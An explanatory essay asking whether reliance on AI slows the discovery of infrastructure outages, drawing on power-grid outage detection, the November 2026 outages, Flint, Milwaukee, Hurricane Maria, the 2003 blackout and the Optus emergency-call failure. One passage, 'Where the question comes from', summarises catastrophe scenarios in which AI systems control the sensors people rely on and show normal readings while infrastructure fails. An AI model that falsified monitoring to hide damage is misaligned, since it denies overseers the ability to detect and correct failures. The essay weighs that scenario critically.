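# Does reliance on AI for information make infrastructure outages slower to discover?

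## How does a society learn that something has stopped working?

Infrastructure means the equipment and organisations that supply electricity, water, telephone service, transport and payments, and now also the email and office software that most workplaces run on. When part of it fails, someone has to find out before anyone can repair it. A household may know within a second that its power is gone, while the electricity company learns of it some minutes later and people in the next town hear nothing. How soon each of them finds out depends on the channels that carry the news. Software now runs or filters many of those channels: chatbots answer questions about current events, ranking programs choose which posts people see, and automated systems answer phone calls. People disagree about whether this makes outages slower or faster to discover.

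### One power cut, stage by stage

Suppose a branch falls on a power line. A fuse blows or a circuit breaker trips, cutting off the damaged section so the fault can't spread, and a few hundred homes beyond it lose power. Utilities track outages by these devices. *Data-driven quantification and visualization of resilience metrics of power distribution system* (2025) uses records from 2004 to 2024 that link outages to the damaged component, blown fuse or tripped breaker that caused them.

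Residents notice a power outage immediately, then check whether it affects only them by looking across the street or at the fuse box. Some call the utility, while others assume a neighbour already has, or go to bed. Because customers may be slow to call, *Outage Detection in Partially Observable Distribution Systems* (2019) describes telephone calls alone as an unreliable way to detect outages. It adds that small utilities in particular still depended on calls and manual inspection.

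Next, the utility has to link the reports. Calls go into a customer information system, which passes them to an outage management system that matches them to a map of the network. A single call could mean one faulty fuse box, but six calls from homes served by the same line fuse point to that fuse. Customers who call about a problem in their own home can mislead the search and cause the utility to send out a truck unnecessarily, as *Multi-Source Data Fusion Outage Location in Distribution Systems via Probabilistic Graph Models* (2020) points out. Traditionally the utility had little other information, since it measured voltage and current only at its substations, each of which feeds many streets.

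The operator recognises the outage when a dispatcher accepts that part of the network has failed and sends a crew. This requires escalation, which means passing a report from whoever received it to someone able to act on it. A report can stall at this step, for instance if the person who took the call logs it as one household's problem. *Quick Line Outage Identification in Urban Distribution Grids via Smart Meters* (2021) attributes both the delay and the vagueness of outage information to the human steps in this process.

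The wider public may learn of the power cut from the outage map on the utility's website, from local radio or from a friend. The utility's explanation comes last, after the crew finds the branch that caused the outage, and the power may already be back by then.

Outage records tend to begin with the first report, so they cannot show how long people took to report the failure. *Fragmentation of outage clusters during the recovery of power distribution grids* uses records of 682,733 outages from the websites of three American electricity companies. The times are given to the minute, but the first time in each entry is when the outage was reported. If the first customer to call does so twenty minutes after the power fails, the outage looks twenty minutes shorter than it was.

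### Channels, and when two of them are really one

A channel is any route by which news of a disruption reaches someone who can act on it or spread it. Most infrastructure has several:

- Automatic sensors, from the instruments in a substation to smart electricity meters, which can send a "last-gasp signal" as they lose power.
- Calls and messages from customers to the operator or to an emergency number.
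- Staff in the field, such as line crews, train drivers and air traffic controllers.
- Neighbours, whether over the fence or in a group chat.
- Reporters and broadcasters, who can tell people far from the failure, and can press an operator that would prefer to keep quiet.
- Outside monitoring services. The website Downdetector counts the complaints that users submit about online services. PowerOutage.us gathers the figures that American utilities publish, and EAGLE-I, a platform that Oak Ridge National Laboratory created, does the same for the federal government.

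Operators often combine several sources of outage information. In *Distribution System Outage Detection using Consumer Load and Line Flow Measurements*, Sevlian, Zhao and colleagues (2015) mention systems that use customer calls, control-room data and smart meter replies. *POTracker* (2026) presents a language model that converts outage reports into one standard form, whether they come as a utility's data file, an emergency responder's message or a resident's own words.

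Having many channels helps only if they do not all fail together. Two channels are independent when each keeps working if the other fails, because they share no equipment, software, staff or source. Many channels that look separate are not independent. Brelsford, Tennille and colleagues (2024), in *A dataset of recorded electricity outages by United States county 2014–2022*, explain that EAGLE-I copies the utilities' public outage maps every fifteen minutes, and that by 2022 it covered 92% of customers. Those maps update automatically from the utilities' own outage management systems. PowerOutage.us checks the same kind of web page every ten to twenty minutes, according to *Association of social vulnerability factors with power outage burden in Washington state*. Someone who looks at the utility's map, then at PowerOutage.us, then at a news story quoting PowerOutage.us has read one source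 three times. If an outage never got into the utility's system, it will not appear in any of the three.

The copied figures can also be out of date. Brelsford and colleagues often found that a utility had opened a new map and left the old one online, so the EAGLE-I team checks by hand any utility whose number has not changed for more than four days. Heavy traffic during a storm can also keep a map from loading when many people have lost power, though the next pass usually gets the data. The 8% of customers the platform misses belong mostly to small, rural or municipal utilities without robust computer systems. Small utilities are also the most likely to rely on telephone calls, so the national monitor is weakest where a second way to detect outages would help most.

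Downdetector doesn't use the operators' own figures, so it is a better second opinion, but it still needs the internet. Tangermann reported in *The Internet Crashed So Hard This Morning That Downdetector Went Down* that a failure at Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, briefly took Downdetector offline in November 2025. The same failure disrupted the social network X, where people post about outages, and ChatGPT, which some of them would have asked. Engineers call a single fault that disables several channels together a common-cause failure.

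### Three audiences

The people affected by a disruption, the operator and everyone else may learn of it at very different times, so each has a separate time to recognition, which begins when the disruption starts. For the people affected, it ends when they notice that the service is gone. For the operator, it ends when someone able to act accepts that the service has failed, which may be well after the first call comes in. For everyone else, it ends when the news is available outside the affected group.

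The 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States and Canada cut power to more than 50 million people. Those who were awake knew at once, but Brelsford and colleagues recount that it took several hours to estimate how many people had lost power. Utilities also couldn't see enough of one another's networks while the failure was spreading. In response, the US Department of Energy began the work that became EAGLE-I.

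The third audience may never hear about small failures. Federal incident reports fully cover only outages that affect more than 50,000 customers or 300 megawatts, and an outage in one neighbourhood falls far below that. *Exploratory analysis of high-resolution power interruption data reveals spatial and temporal heterogeneity* (2019) lists two other public sources, the utility's live web page and yearly reliability averages. Once the live page has changed, outsiders have only the averages.

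### November 2026: quick news, slow explanations

Between 11 and 17 November 2026, failures affected Microsoft's office software, the Federal Aviation Administration, which runs US air traffic control, the bank JPMorgan Chase, United Airlines, Apple, the hotel company Marriott and the National Security Agency, which collects foreign signals intelligence. The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the failures were linked or that a cyberattack caused them, according to an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?* (2026).

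Microsoft's failure is the easiest to time. The company said it began at 16:17 UTC on 12 November, late morning in New York. Business Today's *Microsoft 365 disruption hits 74 countries; Outlook, Teams and Copilot knocked offline* cites Downdetector figures showing that complaints about the email program Outlook began to climb at about 17:25. International Business Times' *Microsoft 365 Down Again?* reports that Microsoft publicly said it was investigating shortly before 18:00. By 18:25, complaints about five Microsoft services were arriving at 19,650 a minute, compared with fewer than 15 on an ordinary Thursday. The wider public therefore took between 70 and 100 minutes to recognise the failure, though part of that delay may be because the service was failing gradually while most users could still work.

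Microsoft took four days to give a preliminary explanation, in which it blamed a software bug, a surge of traffic and reduced server capacity. When an outage began can depend on what one takes the cause to be. The bug had been in Microsoft's servers since July, and Bloomberg's *US Electronic Spy Agency Suffers Classified Network Outage* reports that a routine rerouting of traffic exposed it on 11 November, a day before Microsoft's starting time for the outage.

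In the meantime, users on X suspected a cyberattack and passed around reports of trouble at Google and Amazon. People speculated because no cause had been confirmed, an analyst at the data company GlobalData said in IT-Online's *Microsoft outage exposes risks of concentrated digital workflows* (2026). A flood of complaints is good evidence that something is wrong but much weaker evidence of the cause. In October 2025 thousands of people reported a failure at Amazon's cloud service while Amazon insisted that it was working normally. Tom's Guide's *Is AWS down?* suggested they might be feeling the effects of an outage at Microsoft's rival service, Azure. Downdetector received 6.4 million American reports in the week to 17 November 2026, four times its usual number, but it does not determine causes, as the research director of its parent company stressed in UA.News' *Downdetector logs 6.4 million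 US outage reports in a week*.

FAA staff were the first to notice trouble in the agency's network. It began at around 3:30 p.m. Eastern time on 13 November, according to MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop*, and reached 17 of the 22 regional control centres. The Los Angeles Times' *FAA leader faces Congress* (2026) says controllers reported intermittent radar and communications signals, at times on the backup lines as well as the primary ones. The FAA halted departures nationwide for more than four hours, which would have been hard for the public to miss. Traffic resumed at 8:15 p.m., so the agency must have recognised the problem in under an hour.

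Nearly three weeks later the parties still disagreed about the cause. On 30 November L3Harris, the contractor that maintains the network, blamed an incompatibility between two types of router. The next day FAA head Bryan Bedford told a House subcommittee that a technician had forced through an installation on a faulty fibre-optic line, according to FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*. MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy called it the vendor's error and asked the department's inspector general to investigate.

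The NSA's failure was different because the operator and the people affected belonged to one secretive organisation, so everyone else depended on them to talk. A source told Bloomberg that the agency's classified internal network had been down since at least early morning on 17 November. A recorded message told non-emergency staff to arrive no earlier than noon. Cox Media Group's *NSA internal communication system down* (2026) records that CNN broke the news, citing six people, and that the agency had issued a statement by 2:20 p.m. One source told The New York Times that the system had been unstable for weeks. Beth Sanner, a former senior intelligence official, thought the outage probably would not have made the news at another time. If so, the public found out because insiders were willing to speak in a week when reporters were already looking for outages.

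Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, attributed the whole cluster of outages to institutions patching and upgrading old systems at about the same time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Classified communications network at the National Security Agency goes down* (2026). The Week's *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* reports that some members of Congress did not believe the timing was a coincidence, and that some consumers stocked up on food, water and batteries. People doubted the explanation, but nobody disputed that the services had failed, and a long argument about causes does not show that the failures were discovered slowly.

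### Where the question comes from

Part of the interest in slow discovery comes from writing about AI catastrophe. Some accounts imagine a future economy in which AI systems build the factories, run the communications and maintain the sensors that people use to check on both. People judge the systems by their results, which look good. When the monitoring fails, the sensors continue to show normal readings while the physical infrastructure breaks down. These scenarios involve AI systems far more pervasive than today's, but they assume that large-scale damage could occur without anyone outside the monitoring system reporting it, and that assumption can be examined now. People who live near a burnt-out substation can report it, so false data would hide the damage only if their reports also went missing.

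The more ordinary worry is that reports can go missing without any deception. A caller who once reached a person may now reach software that files the report and alerts no one. Someone who once heard the local news may now ask an AI assistant, meaning a chatbot or search summary that answers in its own words, usually after a web search. In the first minutes of an outage, there may be nothing on the web for it to find. A ranked feed, which orders posts by predicted interest rather than by time, may not show a neighbour's warning until the next day. Where the local newspaper has closed, no reporter rings the utility. On this view, each layer between people and information removes a few people who would have noticed or reported the outage, and the layers may share the same cloud provider.

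The opposite expectation is that automation speeds up discovery, because the old channels were poor. Customers call late or not at all, sometimes because they assume a neighbour has already called. Call-takers misjudge what they hear, and in 2003 it was hours before anyone could count the people without power. Sensors can report a fault without waiting for a call, including overnight. EAGLE-I compiles figures for 146 million customers every fifteen minutes, and a language model can turn a rambling message into a record that a dispatcher can use. But automation can also add faults of its own. In Microsoft's outage, servers that failed automated health checks dropped out of service, and their traffic overwhelmed the remaining servers.

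Both expectations can be right about different failures. A new sensor makes up for a person who no longer calls to report a fault only if it can detect the same fault and keeps working when the fault occurs.

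## Which disruptions do people notice themselves, and which show only in data?

Some failures, such as power outages, are obvious to anyone they affect, but others can harm people without their noticing, such as lead in drinking water, which they can't taste. Whether software slows discovery therefore depends partly on who can notice a failure and what information they must compare to do so.

### Three classes of disruption

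A directly experienced disruption is one that affected people notice themselves, such as a power cut, a dry tap or a phone with no signal. They only need to compare the service now with how it was a few minutes earlier. They may misjudge the cause or extent of the disruption, but they are rarely wrong about having lost the service.

When a service is used only on demand, a failure stays hidden until someone tries to use it. A hospital's backup generator can sit broken for months while the mains supply works. Only people who dial the emergency number notice a fault that blocks emergency calls, like the one at the Australian telephone company Optus in 2025, and they may be too busy with the emergency to report it. Operators can find these faults first by placing test calls and starting the generator on a schedule.

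A statistically inferred disruption, such as the four examples in the table, shows only when someone compares many cases or measurements. "Excess deaths" means deaths beyond the number that would have occurred anyway.

| Disruption | What someone must count | What to compare it with | Who usually holds the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contaminated water | Test results from taps or patients | The legal limit, and the same months in earlier years | Water utility, laboratories, health department |
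| Excess deaths | All registered deaths | The number expected for that season and population | Civil registry |
| Shrinking grid reserves | Spare generating capacity | Forecast demand, plus a margin for breakdowns | Grid operator |
| Food shortage upstream | Stocks and shipments at farms, mills and ports | Usual orders | Wholesalers, agriculture ministry |

Only a few organisations hold the figures in each case, so a delay at one of them can delay everybody.

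### Flint: residents could smell the water but not the lead

On 25 April 2014 Flint, Michigan, then under a state-appointed emergency manager, switched from treated water bought from Detroit to water from the Flint River. The river water was corrosive, and the city did not treat it to protect the pipes, so lead leached into the supply of about 99,000 people. Residents soon complained of discoloured, foul-smelling water and of rashes, hair loss and vomiting, according to a 2016 federal court brief by Concerned Pastors for Social Action and other plaintiffs. But residents could not have known about the lead in their blood without a medical test, as *A Case Study of Environmental Injustice* points out.

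The official water tests were reassuring, but the sampling was poor. In the first six months of monitoring, nine samples in ten contained no more than 6 parts per billion of lead, and federal rules call for action only above 15. The state's environmental department responded with a second round of monitoring, according to Bridge Michigan's timeline. The Flint Water Advisory Task Force's *Final Report* (2016), which the governor commissioned, found that city staff had not identified the homes with lead service pipes or taken enough samples from high-risk homes. Residents were also told to run their taps for five minutes the night before sampling, which tends to lower the reading.

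The state health department had better evidence in its own records of children's blood tests. In July 2015 a department researcher, Cristin Larder, checked whether the share of children with high lead levels had risen after the switch. Only July, August and September 2014 were above the control limit, the top of the range expected from ordinary variation. Larder told colleagues that this did not establish a cause but "does warrant further investigation", according to FactCheck.org's *False Claims About Flint Water*. The department attributed the rise to the season. Its analysis also diluted the effect by including everyone under 16, although researchers normally look at children under five.

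People outside the state government pushed it to act on lead in Flint's water. Marc Edwards, an engineer at Virginia Tech, reported very high lead levels in the water on 27 August 2015, according to the Michigan Civil Rights Commission's *Flint Water Crisis Report*. On 24 September Mona Hanna-Attisha, a paediatrician at a Flint hospital, announced that the share of the city's young children with elevated blood lead had nearly doubled. The Detroit Free Press published an analysis of the blood tests on 29 September. The health department disputed these findings until 1 October, and the city went back to Detroit water on 16 October.

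Official acceptance therefore came more than 17 months after the switch. Most of that time passed before Larder's analysis, although the data for the summer of 2014 already existed. The department changed its position nine weeks after that analysis. Blood lead rose again in the summer of 2015, but nobody detected this until October, according to Flint Water Study (2016), the website of Edwards's team. The task force criticised the health department for analysing its own data too slowly, and the governor's office for relying almost entirely on a few staff in one or two departments. It credited residents, experts inside and outside government, and journalists with bringing the crisis to light.

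### Milwaukee: mass illness before anyone blamed the water

Milwaukee's 1993 outbreak was discovered much faster because the contamination made people ill within days. From 23 March, the water leaving the city's southern treatment plant was markedly cloudier than usual. It carried *Cryptosporidium*, a parasite that survives chlorine and causes severe diarrhoea. Mac Kenzie and colleagues estimated in *A massive outbreak in Milwaukee of cryptosporidium infection* (1994) that the parasite made 403,000 people ill.

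The early signs of the outbreak reached different people, who did not share them. Customers complained to the water utility about smell, colour and taste weeks in advance, the health official Paul Biedrzycki later told the radio station WUWM. He thought the city could have identified the outbreak sooner if the utility and health staff had communicated more openly. Shoppers rushed to buy diarrhoea medicine, which people joked about on television, according to Gonzalez (2015). Healio's *Cryptosporidium in Milwaukees water supply caused widespread illness* (2012) recounts that the alarm finally came from hospitals and schools, where many nurses and teachers were off sick.

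Reports of widespread absences reached the authorities on Monday 5 April. On Tuesday officials still denied any link to the water, according to the Encyclopedia of Milwaukee. On Wednesday investigators identified the parasite, and the mayor immediately told residents to boil their water. His warning came 15 days after the water turned cloudy but only two days after the absence reports.

Part of the delay came from the parasite's incubation period. *The Elderly and Waterborne Cryptosporidium Infection* (Naumova, Egorov and colleagues, 2003) found that older people's emergency visits rose five to six days after the water became cloudier, which matches that period. Even perfect reporting of illness could not have removed those days, though a prompt response to the cloudiness might have. The rest of the delay came from not looking for the parasite, which American health officials thought of as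 a subtropical problem. Mac Kenzie and colleagues concluded that neither the water standards nor the testing of patients was adequate to detect the outbreak.

People with diarrhoea knew they were ill, but they could not tell from home that they shared a cause. According to IChemE, the chemical engineers' professional body, investigators narrowed down the cause by comparing nursing homes in different parts of the city, whose residents rarely drink water anywhere else. The illness was concentrated in the south. The figure of 403,000 came from a later survey of randomly selected telephone numbers.

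### Hurricane Maria: from 64 deaths to 2,975

Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico on 20 September 2017 and cut off electricity and telephones, in some places for months. In December the government put the death toll at 64, counting only deaths that doctors had attributed to the storm. In practice, these were deaths from floods, flying debris and collapsing buildings. Most doctors had no formal training in filling out death certificates, according to George Washington University's *Ascertainment of the Estimated Excess Mortality from Hurricane María in Puerto Rico*. Some were reluctant to blame the hurricane because the judgement seemed subjective or because they feared legal liability. Someone who died of heart failure after weeks without power could easily be recorded as a natural death.

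Staff at the civil registry were among the first to see the wider pattern. Puerto Rico normally has about 75 deaths a day, and once the registry was operating again, they saw considerably more. When they checked the certificates, few mentioned the hurricane. The registry had lost power too and had to process deaths on paper, so the average time from death to registration rose from 12 days to 17. Local leaders also tried to report what they were seeing, but told the researchers that the health department did not follow up adequately.

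The university team counted every death, whatever cause the certificate gave. The registry recorded 16,608 deaths from September 2017 to February 2018. Using a model built from records going back to 2010, the team estimated that there would have been 13,633 without the hurricane. The difference is 2,975 (95% confidence interval 2,658 to 3,290). The excess had already reached 1,271 by the end of October. The team published its estimate on 28 August 2018, just over eleven months after the storm, and the governor accepted it the same day, as Mic's *Hurricane Maria caused an estimated 2,975 deaths in Puerto Rico* reported.

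The figure depends on the baseline. About 8% of the population left during those months, which lowered the number of expected deaths, so a model that ignored the departures would have found a smaller excess. *Many old people taking care of old people* cites an estimate of 1,205, while *Hurricane María and Public Health in Puerto Rico* mentions a Harvard survey that put the toll as high as 4,645. *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria* reports that a review of the competing methods favoured 3,000 to 3,500. Even the lowest of these estimates is almost 19 times the official count.

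### Why a small rise needs someone to count

If all the excess deaths in September and October 2017 came after the hurricane, Puerto Rico had about 30 extra deaths a day. That is one every two or three days in each of its 78 municipalities, if the deaths were spread evenly. A mayor or funeral director might suspect that more people than usual were dying, but could not rule out chance.

The rise in Flint was smaller still. *Blood Lead Levels Among Children Aged <6 Years* (Kennedy, Yard and colleagues, 2016) compared tests from the year before the switch with those from the eight months after it. The share of elevated tests rose from 3.1% (74 of 2,408) to 5.0% (84 of 1,694). At the old rate, about 52 of the later tests would have been elevated, so the rise amounted to some 32 children in a city of 99,000.

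Those children were also spread over many months. Flint had about 200 tests a month, which would give six elevated results at the old rate and ten at the new one. Even at the old rate, chance alone would produce ten or more in about one month in ten, so the rise becomes convincing only when someone adds up several months.

Anyone who adds up the test results also has to allow for the season. Children's blood lead tends to rise in warm weather, partly because they play outside more. *Children's Blood Lead Seasonality in Flint, Michigan* found that the share of elevated results rose from 3.6% in the third quarter of 2013 to about 7% in the same quarter of 2014. In the first quarter of 2015 it was 2.3%, the same as a year earlier, so anyone who compared only the winters would have seen nothing wrong. After adjusting for age and season, Kennedy and colleagues still found that the odds of an elevated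 result were 46% higher after the water switch, though with a wide confidence interval of 6% to 101%.

One family's test cannot show that the water raised a child's blood lead, because the child may have swallowed dust from old paint, which is a more typical source. To find out, someone needs records that health departments have and parents don't: how many children took the test, what the results were in earlier years and, ideally, what happened in a town with different water. *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Horizon Scanning for Infectious Diseases* (2025) notes that even for professionals, data are usually so noisy that one odd reading is rarely enough to raise an alarm.

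Individual reports still matter because they tell the people who collect data where to look. In November 2010, several employers in Östersund, Sweden, told the county medical office that 10% to 20% of their staff had stomach illness. *Large Outbreak of Cryptosporidium hominis Infection Transmitted through the Public Water Supply* reports that the office then arranged tests, which found the parasite in 14 of 20 patients. On the day the results came in, the authorities told residents to boil their water. The local health advice line had also received many calls, mostly from the same municipality. A later study, *Early outbreak detection by linking health advice line calls*, matched the calls to the areas that each water source served, and concluded that doing so at the time could have revealed the outbreak earlier.

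When a rise in illness is large, a few reports may be enough to reveal it. In Melbourne in 2025, many people in two unconnected groups fell ill after swimming at the same pool on successive days. Health officials recommended heavy chlorination straight away, and laboratory confirmation came 72 hours after the treatment, according to *A large outbreak of cryptosporidiosis at a pool in Melbourne, Australia, 2025*.

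### How disruptions move between classes

People eventually notice some disruptions without any data, but only after the easiest time to act has passed. A wholesaler may see deliveries shrink for weeks while shops keep selling from stock, and customers notice only when the stock runs out. People don't notice that a power grid has little spare capacity until a power station breaks down on a cold evening and the operator has to cut off their electricity. A power cut can also reveal that a backup generator doesn't work.

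A disruption that everyone notices can also have effects that show only in data. Everyone in Puerto Rico noticed the power cut, but it contributed to deaths that showed up only in a statistical comparison. It also disabled the office that counted deaths.

In Flint, people's reactions to one water problem probably made another harder to detect. In January 2015 the city warned residents about by-products of water disinfection, which were unrelated to lead. Kennedy and colleagues think many people then switched to bottled water. The share of children's blood tests showing elevated lead fell from 5.0% to 3.9%, and after adjustment it was no longer clearly higher than before the city changed its water source. The drop was good for the children but weakened the statistical evidence of the lead problem.

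### Does AI matter only for hidden disruptions?

People affected by a power cut know that their lights are out, so AI assistants and ranked feeds make little difference to whether they notice, though they may matter a great deal for contaminated water. The operator and the wider public still depend on calls, posts and maps to learn of a power cut, and software can delay any of these.

Power cuts have the advantage of generating many reports. Suppose 50 households report one to an automated system that passes only one report in ten to someone able to act. About five reports still get through. If only three people discover and report that an emergency number is dead, the same system has a 73% chance of losing all three reports, assuming it loses each one independently. On-demand failures produce few reports, and often no institution keeps a count that would reveal them, so they may be more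 vulnerable to poor call handling than either of the other classes.

When people cannot sense a disruption themselves, AI adds to the delay only if it displaces a better source, such as a reporter who would have called Edwards. People have always relied on intermediaries to learn about such disruptions, and the long delays in Flint and Puerto Rico happened without AI assistants. An assistant that answered from official statements in August 2015 would probably have repeated the state's assurances about Flint's water, but a resident who read those statements directly would have found the same assurances.

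Reliance on AI could also leave health officials with fewer cases to count. Officials in Östersund could use the advice line because it recorded where callers lived. Someone who describes the same symptoms to a chatbot may leave no trace with the health service, and if many people did so, calls could stay flat while illness spread. The company running the chatbot might see the cluster, but the health service would benefit only if the company shared that information. This is conjecture, because the Swedish outbreak happened long before people consulted chatbots.

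### Automated surveillance and its limits

Computers are well suited to the repetitive comparisons needed to find hidden disruptions. Automated outbreak detection uses past data to estimate how many cases to expect, sets a threshold above that estimate, and issues a signal when the actual count exceeds the threshold. *Requirements and Implementation Challenges of Automated Outbreak Detection Systems*, a September 2026 study of practice in the European Union, stresses that people must then investigate whether the signal reflects a real outbreak.

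Newer systems look for signs of outbreaks before doctors reach a diagnosis. *AI-driven early infectious disease detection in Dutch primary care*, published in December 2025, tested software that reads family doctors' notes, picks out unusual consultations and groups similar ones, without needing a list of diseases to look for. In past records, it found a small cluster from February 2020, before the Netherlands had confirmed its first case of COVID-19. *AI-Enabled Diagnostic Prediction within Electronic Health Records* (Goncalves, Cadena and colleagues, 2025) trained models on 4.5 million patient records to predict, at 24-hour intervals, who would be diagnosed with certain kinds of illness, including stomach infections. Health officials could then look for clusters without waiting for every final diagnosis.

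These results suggest that automation can find weak signals sooner. However, the Dutch result is retrospective, and an important cluster is easier to recognise when one knows what came next. *From Knowledge to Legitimacy* (2026) describes systems that combine health records with weather, web and wastewater data, but reports limited evidence of real-world use in low- and middle-income countries, where data and connectivity are often lacking.

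How well a system works depends heavily on what it measures. *Applications of Artificial Intelligence in the Control of Infectious Diseases* describes a model that identified about 80% of active COVID-19 transmission from ambulance records in Lombardy, Italy. Pharmacy sales did much worse in one study listed in *Correction to: The effectiveness of syndromic surveillance*, detecting only 4% to 14% of what they were meant to detect. After the Milwaukee outbreak, some researchers had suggested that sales of diarrhoea medicine might have given early warning, and federal agencies recommended tracking them.

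More sensitive measures can bring more false alarms. In an influenza study described in the review *Syndromic Surveillance*, emergency-room visits had a sensitivity of 81% but a specificity of 75%, so a quarter of the periods without an epidemic would have triggered an alarm. Staff who investigate too many false alarms may start to ignore alarms. Software can also help with this problem. Researchers in China trained a model to separate true outbreaks of foodborne illness from the many false ones that a national reporting system had flagged.

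Slow changes are especially hard to detect. One widely used rule compares each day with the previous seven, according to *Ensemble-labeling of infectious disease time series to evaluate early warning systems*. That suits a sudden outbreak like Milwaukee's, but if lead levels rise gradually over a summer, the baseline rises too, and the rule can miss the change. Detecting the rise in Flint required a comparison with earlier summers.

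If the health department's system had automatically run Larder's comparison at the end of each quarter, it could have flagged the rise in the autumn of 2014, about nine months before Larder did. That might not have prevented the nine-week delay after Larder's finding, when the department had the result but attributed it to the season.

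## How have failures gone unrecognised while signs of them existed?

Michigan's health department had evidence of Flint's lead problem for nine weeks but attributed it to the season. Electricity and telephone companies have similarly explained away evidence of failures, though for minutes or hours. In Ohio in 2003 and Australia in 2025, callers correctly reported a failure to the company responsible, which either doubted them or did not pass the report on. In Türkiye in 2023, an earthquake alert service sent its strongest warning to almost none of the people who needed it, and they had no way to tell that a warning was missing.

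### Ohio, 14 August 2003: the alarms went quiet

On 14 August 2003, alarm software at the Ohio electricity company FirstEnergy failed almost two hours before the lights went out across the north-east, shortly after 16:00. Operators relied on this software to sound an alarm and put a message on their screens whenever a line switched off or a measurement passed its limit. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004), the last valid alarm arrived at 14:14. The software then stalled while processing a single alarm, and new data piled up behind it. The rest of the computer system went on collecting accurate measurements, so operators could still have looked up any line by hand, but without an alarm they had no reason to.

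A dead alarm is an on-demand failure, because until something goes wrong it looks like a working alarm with nothing to report. FirstEnergy had no software to check that its alarms still worked. NERC, which oversees the reliability of the North American grid, lists this gap first among the causes in its report *August 14, 2003, Blackout*. The silence was itself a sign of the failure, because on a typical day scores of routine alarms would have printed in the time the operators took to become suspicious.

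FirstEnergy's computer staff also had signs of the failure. Terminals at remote sites began to fail at 14:20, and each failure automatically paged an engineer. At 14:41 the main server failed. The system moved all its programs to a backup, including the stalled alarm program, and the backup failed at 14:54. By 15:08 the staff had restarted the main server, seen that every expected program was running, and concluded that they had fixed the problem, but the alarm program was still frozen. The staff had not told the operators about the failure, and they did not ask whether the alarms were working again. NERC found that a full test at that point, less than three minutes after FirstEnergy lost the first of three major lines, would have exposed the fault.

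Those lines touched overgrown trees and switched off at 15:05, 15:32 and 15:41. Meanwhile people outside the control room kept ringing in, and the task force reconstructed the calls from transcripts:

| Time | Caller | Report | FirstEnergy's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:32 | American Electric Power (AEP), a neighbouring utility | A line the two companies shared had switched off and on again | Operators had seen nothing; they discussed the call at 14:51 but did not pursue it |
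| 15:19 | AEP | Equipment at the site confirmed the event | No alarm, so no problem |
| From 15:35 | Two power stations and FirstEnergy's own Pennsylvania control centre | Voltage spikes and triggered fault recorders | Something was wrong, but probably on somebody else's system |
| 15:36 | MISO, the coordinator that oversaw FirstEnergy's part of the grid | Losing one line would overload another (the first had already failed) | FirstEnergy later said the call led it to discover another lost line; investigators found no record of this |
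| 15:45 | A tree-trimming crew | They had seen a tree cause a fault, but named the wrong line | The operator could see power flowing on the line they named |
| 15:56 | PJM, the neighbouring coordinator | A fourth major line was over its emergency limit | "AEP must have lost some major stuff" |

At 15:42, 88 minutes after the last alarm and 70 minutes after AEP's first call, an operator finally told the computer staff that nothing on the screens seemed to be updating. "I think we've got something seriously sick," the operator said. Three minutes later the shift supervisor warned a manager that they seemed to be losing the system. But FirstEnergy never declared an emergency, and its staff were still blaming a neighbour at 15:56, as the last row of the table shows. At 16:05:57 the fourth line failed and started a cascade that NERC considered difficult or impossible to stop.

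The operators were comparing partial reports from outsiders with a system that had usually been right. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force concluded that they unknowingly used outdated information to discount accurate reports. The reports also reached different people, who rarely shared them. One key operator sat across the hall from the others, the operators kept separate handwritten logs, and the room had no wall map that would have made a lost line obvious. Some callers also misreported or dismissed their own evidence. The tree crew named the wrong line, and a minute after its 15:19 call, AEP decided to treat its own substation's reading as a fluke.

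MISO should have provided a second check. It was receiving accurate data from FirstEnergy, but its software displayed them as changes to individual circuit breakers and did not show that a line had failed. Its model of the grid had also stopped producing results because it did not include a line failure elsewhere in the region. MISO learned of the 15:05 failure only that evening, when staff reviewed the breaker log. MISO's problems were unrelated to FirstEnergy's frozen alarms, so this was not a common-cause failure. Both organisations happened to have poor monitoring that afternoon, and each could assume that the other would notice a failure.

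Recognising the problem earlier might have prevented the wider blackout. The task force's simulations indicate that if FirstEnergy had deliberately cut off some customers around Cleveland and Akron before 15:41, the fourth line would have stayed in service. The operators had the authority to do this but did not know they needed to.

### Optus, 18 September 2025: five callers got it right

Shortly after midnight on 18 September 2025, Nokia, a contractor for the telephone company Optus, began the sixteenth of eighteen firewall upgrades, at an exchange in South Australia. An engineer had decided to isolate the equipment first as a precaution, but nobody redirected the calls that ran through it. Ordinary calls soon went through by another route, but most calls to the emergency number, Triple Zero, did not, because a phone has to register with the network afresh for each emergency call.

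The Optus outage lasted about 14 hours and affected South Australia, Western Australia, the Northern Territory and part of New South Wales. Of the 605 people who tried to reach Triple Zero through the affected equipment, 455 never got through. Early reports linked the outage to four deaths, but coverage of the later review mentions two. Optus's board commissioned the review from Kerry Schott and published it in December 2025. The fullest account of its findings appeared in the trade newsletter CommsDay and was reprinted by TelSoc, an Australian telecommunications society.

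The first signs came within minutes. Nokia's staff saw an alert and assumed that the upgrade had caused it. After a second alert about half an hour later, Optus opened an incident and asked whether the firewall work was responsible, but nobody investigated further. Engineers then ran checks to confirm that the work had succeeded, but missed the rising rate of failed calls. Optus's chief executive, Stephen Rue, at first told the public that there had been no alarms. He later told a Senate inquiry that staff had missed key warnings, according to the Australian Computer Society, which summarised the timeline Optus gave the inquiry.

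Optus monitored emergency calls only as a national total, which made a regional failure hard to see. Telstra, the rival company that answers all Triple Zero calls, had the same difficulty. It receives about 32,000 calls a day, so at the average rate, 455 missing calls over 14 hours would be only about 2.4% of the total. Telstra told the inquiry that this was within ordinary daily variation, as iTnews' *Telstra emergency call ops did not spot Optus triple zero outage* reports. Just under a fifth of Australians live in the two states and the territory that bore most of the outage. If they call Triple Zero as often as other Australians, roughly one in eight of their calls went missing, a drop that would have been much easier to see.

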